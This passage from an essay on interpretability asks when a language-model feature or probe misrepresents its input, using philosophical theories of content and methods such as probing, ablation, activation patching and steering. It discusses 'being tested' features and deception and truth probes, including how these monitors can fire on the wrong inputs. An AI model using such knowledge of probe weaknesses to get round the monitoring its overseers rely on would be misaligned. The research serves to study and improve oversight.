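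Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that if a state has the function of representing X, activating it for Y is a mistake. They follow Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who argue that training is a form of selection through learning and can give internal states such functions. Their main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across several languages and in images. It activates most strongly only when the bridge is present, though it may respond weakly to similar bridges or other San Francisco landmarks. They take this as evidence against a broader label such as "bridge" or "famous landmark".

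The weak activations are harder to interpret. If the feature is for the Golden Gate Bridge alone, they are small errors. But a weak response to Alcatraz may help the model predict words about San Francisco, in which case training would tend to preserve it. We can't tell which of these is true from the feature's strongest activations.

What a feature is supposed to detect depends on which of its firings training selected for, rather than merely left in place. Suppose that during training a feature fires on 900 passages in which someone is testing a model, and each firing lowers the loss by 0.02, for a total reduction of 18. It also fires on 300 exam papers that students have pasted in.

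- If each firing on an exam paper raises the loss by 0.01, these firings cost 3 in total. The feature still has a net gain of 15, so training keeps it despite the exam papers. A historical theory can call those firings mistakes.
- If each firing on an exam paper lowers the loss by 0.02, these firings add a gain of 6. They are part of the reason the feature exists, so its function covers exam papers too and the label "being tested" is too narrow.

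The two features could respond identically to every input. To tell them apart, researchers would have to disable each one at different points in training and measure how the loss changed on each kind of text. This is a lot of work, but no comparable experiment is possible for frogs. Beckmann and Queloz stress that researchers can measure and replicate a model's training history if they have access to it.

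Historical theories require a feature to be there because of what it did, and gradient descent can meet that requirement. Gradient descent may not count as selection, since it adjusts one network over and over instead of keeping some variants from a population and discarding others, but historical theories don't need it to resemble evolution in that way.

The three theories differ again on the overdraft sentence. For Millikan, the consumers are the later layers that read the "red" feature. If they respond by raising the probability of words like "crimson" and "paint", which helps only when the text describes something red, the firing is a mistake. If they combine it with the rest of the sentence and raise the probability of "losses", the firing is useful to them.

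On Neander's theory, what a feature is supposed to detect depends on how training shaped the earlier layers that make it fire. If those layers respond to the word "red" in any context, the feature fires correctly on the overdraft sentence. Her theory will often tie a feature's content closely to the surface of the text, so fewer firings count as errors. On Shea's theory, the content depends on whether the feature's correlation with red things or with the word "red" better explains the model's success. When the task is to predict text, there is a strong case for the word.

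Millière and Buckner allow that designers' intentions may give some artificial systems their functions, and researchers build a deception probe to detect deception. When the probe fires on honest text, it has made an error, but this doesn't show that the direction it reads, or anything else inside the model, has made one. A sparse autoencoder feature depends on both the model's training, which shaped the activations, and a separate round of training, which shaped the encoder that reads them. A firing that doesn't fit the feature's label can still help with reconstruction, which is what the encoder's training rewarded.

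### Which stage of training counts?

Developers train a chat model in stages, and each stage can give the same feature a different function. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on example conversations and on human rankings of the model's answers. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at a task.

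Millière and Buckner think next-word prediction creates strong pressure to track grammar, because a model that loses track of whether the subject is singular will choose the wrong verb form. Tracking grammar is a function entirely within language. Citing the philosopher Patrick Butlin, they doubt that next-word prediction could give a state the function of carrying information about the world outside the text. Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning on human preferences can do so. People who rank answers care whether the answers are true, so an internal state may survive fine-tuning because it helped the model describe the world correctly.

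Pretraining data includes many exams. A feature that responds to exam-like wording helps the model predict that lettered options or an answer key will follow, and it helps equally well whether the text comes from a benchmark or a student. If pretraining determines what the feature is supposed to detect, then the feature fires correctly on the student's exam paper, and "being tested" is the wrong label for it.

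Reinforcement learning doesn't obviously change this. The grader scores every attempt, so at this stage the model has no ungraded conversations to distinguish from graded ones. Distinguishing between kinds of grader could increase the model's reward, because they reward different answers. A feature that gained its function this way might be supposed to detect that an automatic checker will run the code, which is not quite what researchers mean by evaluation awareness either.

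Philosophers of biology often prefer recent selection to ancient selection when they assign functions, which would favour the later stages of training. But fine-tuning can leave much of a model almost unchanged, and a feature may have survived it because it helped or only because it did no harm. Baker and colleagues add that retraining can repurpose a representation. They compare this with a region of the human brain that may have evolved to represent faces and objects and now responds to written words. They accept that a single state may have several legitimate functions. If so, the same firing could be correct for the function selected in pretraining and an error for the one selected in fine-tuning.

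### Weights that arose by chance

All of these theories make function depend on the past, and Donald Davidson's Swampman is the best-known objection to that. In his thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact duplicate of a living person. Landau and Keren explain that this is a problem for teleosemantics because Swampman's brain has the same causal organisation as the original's, but neither evolution nor learning shaped it. On a strictly historical theory, his states don't stand for anything, so he can't be mistaken about anything.

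A random number generator could, in principle, write a file of weights identical to a trained model's. The two models would compute the same activations for every input, so a monitor would work equally well on both. Yet a strict historical theorist has to say that the student's exam paper might cause a false detection in the trained model but could not cause one in its twin. Defenders can reply that such a coincidence will never happen, and that what a feature is for depends partly on why it is there, which differs between the two models. This is a fair defence of the word "function", but it gives someone deciding whether to trust a monitor no reason to care about the difference.

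Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but says Swampman would acquire it by interacting with the world and learning from feedback. The chance model could not acquire content this way if its weights stayed frozen, because its successes would change nothing in it. Someone would have to train it further, or at least keep it because it worked, for it to acquire content. Schellenberg, who denies that history settles what a capacity is for, could attribute functions to the chance model straight away.

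Landau and Keren describe a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and target properties grows as models scale. A large model has so many directions that some will match "being tested" on a given dataset by chance. A historical theory gives a principled reason not to call these directions test detectors, since training never favoured them for responding to tests.

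### Accounts that ignore history

Fodor's own solution to the disjunction problem doesn't appeal to history. If dogs stopped setting off the dog state, horses at dusk would stop too, but dogs would still set it off even if horses didn't. Because the dependence runs only one way, the state stands for dogs. The "red" feature's response to debt might not depend on its response to red things in this way. If the feature responds to the word "red", its responses to strawberries and to overdrafts both depend on the word, and neither depends on the other.

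Yetman also leaves history out. He proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state R of a system S to represent z:

1. R carries information about z.
2. S can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables S's robust z-related behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.
4. R plays a causal role in the mechanisms behind that behaviour.

His main example is a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone navigating with the map responds to the streets in many ways but not to the ink, so the map represents only the streets. This helps his account rule out disjunctions. If a model deals robustly with red things but never treats red things and debt as one class, then "red or debt" isn't a good candidate for what the feature represents.

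The twin model with weights from a random number generator would satisfy all four conditions. Yetman deliberately omits a condition on misrepresentation, which the philosopher Jacqueline Harding includes in her account. He argues that whether a representation is accurate doesn't by itself explain whether behaviour succeeds. A driver who reads a perfect map upside down will reliably get lost, and one who uses only highways will do fine with a map that shows only the highways correctly. This is a reasonable point about explanation, but it means his conditions establish that a feature represents red things without determining which of its firings are errors.

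Yetman also replies to the worry that a probe reads z*, something that merely accompanies the target z. Neurons in the first visual area of the brain respond directly to patterns on the retina, yet the brain processes their responses as information about objects. A system can therefore detect something by responding to a correlate of it. A feature that responds to exam-like wording could still be how a model detects tests, provided the rest of the model uses it that way.

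Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, offer an explicit definition of misrepresentation. They write h for an activation that an input x produces and π for a readout, which is any procedure that extracts a signal from activations. On their definition h represents whatever π(h) returns. A reference mapping π̄ gives the true signal for each input, and h misrepresents when

π(h) ≠ π̄(x)

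In one of their examples, a person sees a rope and reports a snake. The readout is the report, "snake", and the reference mapping gives "rope", so the activity in the person's visual cortex misrepresents the rope. They also require the readout to be correct for at least two inputs with different true signals, which excludes systems that give the same answer to everything.

This definition is easy to apply to probes. If the probe is the readout and the researchers' labels are the reference mapping, the probe's firing on the student's exam paper is a misrepresentation. But if we replace the labels for "someone is testing the model" with labels for "exam-like text", the same activation becomes correct. The definition takes the reference mapping as an input, so we can't use it to choose the labels. The condition of two correct answers is also far too weak to show that a probe can recognise tests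 in general.

### Is there a fact to find?

Perhaps some features have no determinate content, or at least none that we could express in ordinary words. Training rewards whatever helps with prediction, and not every useful quantity has to match a human concept. A feature might count steps in an internal computation, or respond to a mixture of contexts that require the same adjustment to the next-word prediction. The examples that activate it most strongly could still look similar enough for someone to name it.

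Williams and colleagues question whether a network has a single correct division into features. In what they call feature splitting, sparse autoencoders find more or fewer features in the same activations depending on choices the experimenters make, and there is no principled way to choose between the results. Suppose a small dictionary contains one "red" feature and a larger one splits it into "red fruit", "red vehicles" and "in the red". The overdraft sentence then causes an off-target activation in the small dictionary and an on-target one in the large dictionary, even though the model is the same. Williams and colleagues would judge each division by how well it helps researchers explain, predict and change the model's behaviour.

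The philosopher Frances Egan goes further, treating content as something theorists posit to explain a system. On her view, a label is a useful summary that fails for off-target activations. Baker and colleagues describe scientific practice that fits this view well. The fusiform face area is a brain region that responds to faces. If it also responds to electrical outlets, it carries information about "faces or outlets". The response to an outlet becomes a misrepresentation only when a scientist assumes that the region's task is to identify people. A scientist who assumes a different task will count different errors, and measuring what is decodable won't settle which scientist is right.

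Wu (2026) raises another doubt in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, arguing that teleosemantics explains a state's content only if the system is already set up to represent things. On this view, language models may never have become such systems. The argument is purely conceptual, and a defender of teleosemantics could answer that a system becomes able to represent things just by being selected to use information.

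Scientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and triggers the attack on prey, but Baker and colleagues report that scientists still debate what those brain states represent. If so much work hasn't settled this for one response in one animal, a description that a language model wrote from twenty text snippets probably hasn't settled what a feature is supposed to detect.

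Scepticism about what a feature detects is most convincing for fine distinctions. There may be no fact about whether a feature stands for "test" or "assessment", because nothing in the model's training or behaviour ever separated the two. But a label only has to be precise enough for the question someone wants to answer with it. Often that question depends on a larger difference, such as the one between "someone is testing the model" and "this text looks like an exam". Some real inputs fit only one of these descriptions, later layers could treat the two differently, and experiments can check whether they do.

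### What would count as evidence of a mistake

Millière and Buckner describe an experiment that could provide such evidence. A model reads a sentence with a singular subject and wrongly predicts a plural verb. A probe for grammatical number, applied to the model's activations, outputs "plural". Researchers then shift the activation until the probe outputs "singular", without changing the other information in it. If the model now predicts a singular verb, it probably made its original error because an internal state misrepresented the subject. Millière and Buckner call this evidence defeasible. It also requires a prior theory of what the state is for, since without one the experiment shows only that the state influences the verb.

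Here is what each account would require before we could say that a feature labelled "being tested" had made a mistake about the student's exam paper:

| Account | What researchers would need to find |
|---|---|
| Millikan | Later layers respond to the feature in a way that helped during training because someone was testing the model, and that doesn't suit the exam paper. |
| Neander | Training shaped the earlier layers to respond to some property of real tests that the exam paper lacks, and something else made them produce the firing. |
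| Shea | The feature's correlation with real tests explains the model's success at a task that training stabilised, and its correlation with exam-like wording doesn't explain it as well. |
| Fodor | Exam papers would stop setting off the feature if real tests did, but real tests would still set it off if exam papers didn't. |
| Yetman | The model uses the feature to deal robustly with real tests. This shows that it represents tests, but calling one firing an error takes a further standard of correctness. |
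| Onoo and colleagues | The readout differs from the reference label. Researchers must already have decided that the label should record real tests. |
| Egan | "Being tested" explains the model's behaviour better than "exam-like text" does, for the purpose at hand. |

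## Does the model use what a probe reads from it?

Once researchers have settled what a state is for, they still have to find the source of the error when the probe fires on the wrong input. The probe, which they added to the model, may have misread the activations, or it may have read them correctly and the model misclassified the input. Only the model's errors are evidence about what the model detects.

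Suppose a "being tested" probe gives two models the same score of 0.75 on the student's exam paper. The first model's later layers treat the paper as homework, and the model explains each answer as it would for any student. Its score is a false positive, caused only by exam-like wording that shifts the activation in the direction of the probe's weights. The second model's score is correct, because its later layers treat the paper as a test and it replies with bare letters, as it does on benchmark questions. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to look at what the rest of the model does with the activation.

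### Harding's three criteria

Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this into a procedure. She divides a model at the layer of interest. The upstream half turns an input s into an activation h(s), and the downstream half turns h(s) into an output. The model is performing some task, which she defines as a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. The activations represent a property Z if they meet three criteria:

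- Information: the activations carry information about Z.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, be wrong about Z.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. She designed them to fit several theories of content, including Millikan's and Neander's. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts them as the criteria for calling activations a representation.

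An ordinary probe is enough to establish Information, which Harding measures as the mutual information between Z and h. A probe's expected loss on new inputs can't fall below H(Z|h), so the activations carry at least H(Z) minus that loss in information about Z. If half the words in a dataset are nouns and half are verbs, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about part of speech. This calculation doesn't involve the downstream half of the model.

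To test Use, researchers reduce the information about Z in h(s) without changing the other information in the activation, then check whether the model does worse at the task. Harding calls this the "ablate" intervention. It should make the predictions of every successful and plausible probe for Z less certain, while the predictions of probes for other properties stay roughly the same. She asks for many probes because nobody knows how the downstream half of the model extracts Z. An intervention checked against only one probe might remove a copy of the information that the model doesn't use.

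The output must also get worse in a way that losing Z would explain. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the probabilities instead become 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the output may be worse, but the model still favors a verb that agrees with the singular subject.

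Harding's "correct" intervention tests for Misrepresentation. Researchers take an input on which the model fails and shift the activation until probes for Z give the true answer, again leaving other properties unchanged. If the output improves, the original activation misrepresented Z. The experiment on singular and plural verbs that Millière and Buckner describe has the same form.

### "John danced waltzes across the room"

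Harding illustrates the tests with an imagined failure of BERT, a language model from 2018. Someone has fine-tuned BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. The full set of tests would go like this:

1. Train several probes to predict parts of speech from BERT's activations, and check them on new sentences.
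2. Take sentences that BERT judges correctly and in which part of speech matters. Reduce the information about part of speech and see whether BERT's judgements get worse.
3. Run the probes on "waltzes" in the rejected sentence. Suppose they all answer "verb".
4. Shift the activation until they answer "noun", while probes for other properties, such as which words depend on which, keep their original answers.
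5. Let BERT finish processing the sentence, and compare its new probability for "grammatical" with the old one.

If the probability rises, for example from 0.2 to 0.8, BERT probably rejected the sentence because it had misclassified the word. If it stays at 0.2, the reading "verb" at this layer did not cause the rejection. The probes may have misread the activation, or BERT may have rejected the sentence because of something else in it.

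A rise could still be misleading if the shift pushes every sentence towards "grammatical". Harding suggests comparing an intervention with random ones of the same size. A researcher could also apply the shift to "John waltzes across the room", where "waltzes" is a verb. Making BERT represent it as a noun should make BERT less likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

The hardest part is leaving everything else unchanged. Nobody can train a probe for every other property, and some properties nearly always occur together. To correct the reading on the student's exam paper, a researcher would have to lower "being tested" without lowering "exam-like wording". Harding recommends working with inputs that have one property without the other. If no intervention can change one without changing the other, she allows that there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

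### Why an accurate probe is not enough

A probe may learn the task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a check for this called a control task. They gave each word type a random label, so that "waltzes" might always count as class 3 and "river" as class 7. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. If a probe scores 97% on real parts of speech and 95% on the random labels, the 97% is weak evidence about what the activations encode. A simpler probe that scored 95% and 60% on the same tasks would provide better evidence, even though it is less accurate on parts of speech.

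A powerful probe can also compute something that the model hasn't computed. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) describes what neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". If later brain areas get all their information about a scene from the retina, anything decodable from those areas is also present in the retina. A sufficiently powerful classifier could therefore recognise faces from retinal activity, although the retina doesn't recognise faces. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes, which can compute little on their own. But most of the steps between a network's layers are nonlinear, as Ivanova and colleagues point out, so a linear probe is only a rough approximation of the next layer.

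Control tasks and linear probes guard against the probe computing a property itself instead of reading it from the model, but they don't show that the model uses the property. Ivanova and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes could decode a property that could not have helped the model with its task, because the experimenters had inserted it at random into half the inputs.

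A linear probe can read a great deal even from untrained networks. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a single layer of neurons that receives many yes-or-no inputs, only a few of which are "yes" at once. It proves that if the layer is wide enough, random weights almost always make the AND of every pair of inputs linearly readable. With 1,000 inputs, that is 499,500 pairs.

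A simplified version with four neurons shows why. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its two inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The weights for the first and second input are (+1, +1) in neuron n₁, (+1, −1) in n₂, (−1, +1) in n₃ and (−1, −1) in n₄. The readout adds the outputs of the neurons whose two weights have the same sign (n₁ and n₄), subtracts the outputs of the other two, and halves the result.

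| Which inputs are "yes"? | n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄ | ½(n₁ − n₂ − n₃ + n₄) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Both | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

The readout is 1 only when both inputs are "yes". A wide random layer contains all four combinations of signs about equally often for every pair of inputs, so the same recipe works for any pair. Other active inputs add noise, which averages out over many neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports a similar pattern of readouts in a toy model whose random first layer stayed frozen during training.

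If the inputs include "has lettered options" and "asks only for the answer", a linear probe for both together could work very well as a test detector, even though training never combined them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the gap between existence and use: a successful probe may have found a function that is available in random activations. The proof covers only idealised inputs and very wide layers, and its readouts come from the known weights instead of from training data. But it suggests a practical baseline, which is to train the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. If that probe reaches 90% and the one on the trained model reaches 92%, the model's training explains very little of the result.

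Researchers sometimes call an explanation that works equally well for a random network a "dead salmon". The name comes from a brain-imaging demonstration in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon and, without the usual correction for making thousands of comparisons, found apparent brain activity. Sparse autoencoders face the same problem. Shi and colleagues note that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points can score nearly as well as fully trained ones.

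A perfect probe score also doesn't mean that the next layer could use the information. Hänni and colleagues show that a linear probe can detect each of two properties perfectly, but with such a small margin that no single further layer could make the AND of the two linearly separable.

### When probes and models rely on different things

A probe can find information that the model uses and still point in the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace this to the way researchers fit the weights. They break the activations into uncorrelated directions and show that a linear regression probe gives each direction the weight

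w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the direction's covariance with the target, σ² is the direction's variance, n is the number of inputs, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Without a penalty (λ = 0), a direction that hardly varies can get a very large weight.

Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance with the target of 0.5, and a second has a variance of 0.000001 and a covariance of 0.00002 that arose by chance. Their weights are 0.5 and 20. The second direction hardly affects the probe's predictions, because its values are tiny, but it accounts for over 99.9% of the squared weight. Intervening along the probe's weights will therefore move the activation almost entirely in the second direction, which the model may not use. A penalty of λ/n = 0.01 fixes this by changing the weights to about 0.495 and 0.002, so that they point almost entirely in the first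 direction.

Emneby and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-7B uses what a probe reads from it, using 8,000 prompts about people born in the twentieth century. In the activation for someone born in the 1920s, for example, they replaced the component along the probe's direction with the value from someone born in the 1980s, then checked whether the predicted decade moved to match. They compared the probes with a direction they had trained directly to produce the intended change in the output.

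| Direction | Error in reading birth year (standardised) | Error in predicted decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Trained on the effects of interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 |

These are mean squared errors. The unpenalised probe had the lowest reading error but the highest intervention error, 13.7, which is exactly the error without any intervention. Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored the probes on the same prompts, which guarantees that the unpenalised probe has the lowest reading error, and they chose the penalty that gave the best intervention results. Even the best direction missed by about two and a half decades on average. But they found the same pattern in a toy transformer where they could list every possible input up to a certain length, so chance correlations from sampling can't be the whole explanation.

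The result also shows that an intervention can fail even when the model uses the information. Earlier work had found a direction for birth year that affects this model's answers. The swap along the unpenalised probe's direction failed because that was the wrong direction, but a researcher who knew only about that probe might have concluded that the model doesn't use birth years at all.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ask which parts of a truth probe's direction matter to the model's answer. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements to label true or false, with instructions to answer deceptively. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each one aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. That is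 far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but 88 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were not in the top 100 for sensitivity.

Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that appeared only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe's reading changed much more when the features only on its list were removed than when the shared features were.

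The gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. The flip rates were then 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. They had also selected the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, so it is unsurprising that those features flipped more answers. The flips didn't make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The model was using something that the probe reads, but it may have been closer to a tendency to answer "True" than to a judgement about what is true.

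*Much Easier Said Than Done* reports a similar mismatch in image classifiers. In AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, the units that linear probes identified as important were only weakly related to the units whose removal harmed performance. Combining a unit's selectivity with its average activity predicted the harm from removing it better than selectivity alone. A unit can respond only to dogs but have such low average activity that removing it barely affects the rest of the network. The paper suggests that probes are still somewhat useful because the units they identify partly overlap with those whose removal harms performance.

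Probe accuracy can also be a poor guide to where in a model something happens. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the text-and-image model Chameleon-7B scored 100% at all 32 layers, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. In a second model, BAGEL, a probe succeeded only at some layers, and intervening along a single direction had no effect.

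### Ablation

Ablation removes something from an activation and lets the model continue. To remove a direction v of length 1, researchers compute

h′ = h − (v·h)v

If the model then does worse at the task, it needed something that the ablation destroyed.

Ablation may destroy more than its target. One common method trains a linear probe, removes the direction it found, trains another, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. Harding objects that a nonlinear probe can sometimes still read the property afterwards, and that the method can damage other properties, because an activation with 4,096 numbers can have at most 4,096 fully independent directions.

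Ablation can also push activations outside their usual range. Suppose one number in h is always close to 5 or close to 8. Setting it to zero removes the difference between the two cases, but it also gives the later layers a value they never received in training. If the output gets worse, either change could be responsible. Replacing the number with the average, 6.5, is a smaller change, but that value never occurs naturally either. Tiwari and colleagues therefore checked how much they had disturbed the model. Removing the shared features took away 5.7% of the activation's length on average, and the model still answered "True" or "False" every time. These checks rule out a general breakdown, but a subtler disturbance could still have changed the model's answers without making them malformed.

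A null result is also ambiguous, since another part of the model may compensate for the missing information. A positive result doesn't show where the model processes the information. Ivanova and colleagues explain that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer harms a model even if the model only starts to process it several layers later.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input. A researcher could run a model on "The men with the children", save an activation, and insert it at the same place when running the model on "The man with the children". If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", something that differs between the two activations affects which verb it predicts. Patching a whole vector is less likely to introduce an unnatural value than setting it to zero, because the model itself produced the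 inserted activation, but that activation can still be inconsistent with the ones around it.

Patching works best when two inputs differ only in the property of interest, and such pairs are hard to find outside simple grammar. It is also awkward for testing mistakes. To correct BERT's activation for "waltzes", a researcher might insert the activation for "tangos" from a sentence that BERT accepts, but this would bring in everything else that BERT computed about "tangos". Harding adds that the researcher would have to assume that BERT classified "tangos" correctly. The patch shows what BERT would do with an activation from another sentence, which may differ from what it would do with a correct activation for "waltzes".

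Patching along one direction is more precise. It changes only the component along v, as in the birth-year experiment:

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

But it can succeed through a dormant pathway, a part of the model that ordinary inputs never engage. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first number records whether someone is testing the model, but the later layers ignore it. The second is always zero on ordinary inputs, though the later layers would respond if it changed. The activation is (4, 0) for a test prompt and (0, 0) for a non-test prompt. If a researcher patches from the test prompt to the non-test prompt along v = (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two directions, the patched activation is (2, 2).

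The output changes because the second number has changed. The model never uses its information about tests, but the swap makes it look as if it does. Patching the whole activation would have given (4, 0) and left the output unchanged. It is therefore a warning sign if patching along a direction changes the output but patching the whole activation doesn't. Checking that each part of the direction varies on ordinary inputs also helps.

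### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, often at every token while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly the direction is added. If adding a "red" direction makes a model write about strawberries and fire engines, later layers respond to that direction by producing text about red things. Researchers can use this to control a model regardless of which inputs normally activate the direction.

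Steering provides little evidence about what a direction detects. A label such as "red" or "being tested" is a claim about which inputs activate the direction, and steering bypasses the inputs. Pressing the test button on a smoke alarm shows that the siren works, but the sensor could be broken or could respond to steam. Similarly, steering along an "evaluation awareness" direction may change how a model behaves even if exam-like wording normally activates that direction.

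Large values of α again produce unusual activations. The test is more informative if α stays within the range that real inputs produce and the size of the effect is predicted in advance. Emneby and colleagues could predict the effect in their toy transformer because they knew the correct output for every value of the target. They judged how faithful a direction was by how closely the output matched the correct one, not just by whether it changed in roughly the right way.

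### What each result supports

| Observation | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts the property on new inputs. | The activations carry information about the property. | Whether the model uses it, and whether a random network would do as well. |
| The same kind of probe does much worse on random labels and on a network with random weights. | The result doesn't come from memorisation or from the architecture alone. | Whether the model uses the information. |
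| Removing the information harms the task in the expected way, and other readings stay the same. | The model needs the information for the task. | Where the model processes it, and whether an unusual activation caused part of the harm. |
| Removing the information has no effect. | The model can do the task without what the researchers removed. | Whether another part compensated, or the probe found the wrong direction. |
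| Patching a whole activation changes the output. | Something that differs between the two inputs matters at that point. | Which property it is. |
| Patching along one direction changes the output. | The output is sensitive to that direction. | Whether ordinary inputs use the same pathway. |
| Steering changes the output. | Later layers respond to the direction. | Which inputs normally activate it. |
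| Correcting a wrong reading improves the output in the expected way. | The model had misjudged the input. | Whether it misjudged this property or one that usually accompanies it. |

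## Why do features fire when the thing they are named after is absent?

Correcting an activation can reveal that a model misjudged its input, but many off-target firings have other causes. A feature may cover more than its label mentions, or it may represent something in the model's reasoning or in text it is about to write. It may also pick up stray activity from unrelated features, and sometimes researchers have switched it on. Features also misfire, and the clearest documented case is a group of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, that influence whether the model responds that it doesn't know an answer.

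### The label is too narrow

An early example is a neuron in CLIP, a vision model that OpenAI announced in 2021. The neuron responded to images of spiders, an image of the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether drawn or in costume. OpenAI called such units multimodal neurons and compared them to a neuron in the human brain that responds to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her, and her written name. A researcher who had seen the CLIP neuron respond only to spiders might have named it "spider" and counted its response to Spider-Man as a false alarm.

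Neuron 1330 in CLIP responded to piggy banks and also to the characters "$$$". OpenAI could trigger this neuron to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Photographs of handwritten words also often caused misclassifications. If the neuron's function is to detect anything related to money, it fired correctly at the dollar signs, and the mistake was in the classification step, which treated a sign of money as evidence that the picture showed a piggy bank. Millikan, who looks at how later steps use a state, could still call the firing itself an error.

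Features in language models can be just as broad. Beckmann and Queloz describe an "eye" feature that Tarng and colleagues found in 2025. It fires on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the colon in the smiley ":)", and on code that draws eyes. Someone who saw stray punctuation and code in the activating text could easily conclude that the feature was noisy.

Sometimes it takes careful investigation to see that a firing is on-target. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It also fired on academic citations, which contain no sums. In one citation, the model was about to predict the year of publication after "Polymer, 36". The journal's volumes are numbered by year, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the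 feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The model was adding in the citation too, so the label "addition problems" was too narrow.

In all these cases the label is wrong and the model has made no mistake. But widening a label after every unexpected firing would bring back the disjunction problem. The citation case supports a wider label because the feature played the same role there as in ordinary sums. OpenAI found an "immigration" neuron that also responds to Latin America, and treated this as a potentially harmful association, which widening the label to "immigration or Latin America" would hide.

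### The model is thinking about the concept

A person can think about aquariums while copying out a sentence about something else. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models can do something similar. He asked them to write a particular sentence while thinking, or while not thinking, about an unrelated word. He then measured how closely the activations on the sentence aligned with a vector for that word.

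In some layers, the activations moved towards "aquariums" although the sentence had nothing to do with them. Telling the model not to think about aquariums produced a weaker response that was still above the baseline. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as directly telling the model to think about it. Every model that Lindsey tested showed the basic pattern, including the less capable ones.

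*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on newer Claude models, examined this with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activation h alters the model's final-layer vectors, at the same token and at all later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. The lens then computes

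scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the model's own matrix for turning a final vector into a score for every token. The function norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top-scoring words are the ones the activation makes the model more likely to output, on average, now or later.

The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word in the readout was "orange" across a range of layers. In the last layers, the readout switched to the end of "crookedly", which the model was about to write.

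Some of these results could arise simply because the instruction contains the word "aquariums" or "citrus", and attention can carry information from there to later tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that merely mentioning a concept can activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, so this kind of firing doesn't prove that the model followed the instruction. A second task is harder to explain this way, because the instruction didn't give the intermediate result or the answer. The researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, and the readout moved from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then, in later layers, to "seven".

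Whether a feature fires can depend on the question, even when the text stays the same. In another experiment, the model read a passage that called for a verb in the past tense. The word "past" appeared in the lens if the question before the passage asked when the events took place, but never if it asked for the next word. The model's next-word predictions were still in the right tense, so it was using the tense information whether or not "past" appeared.

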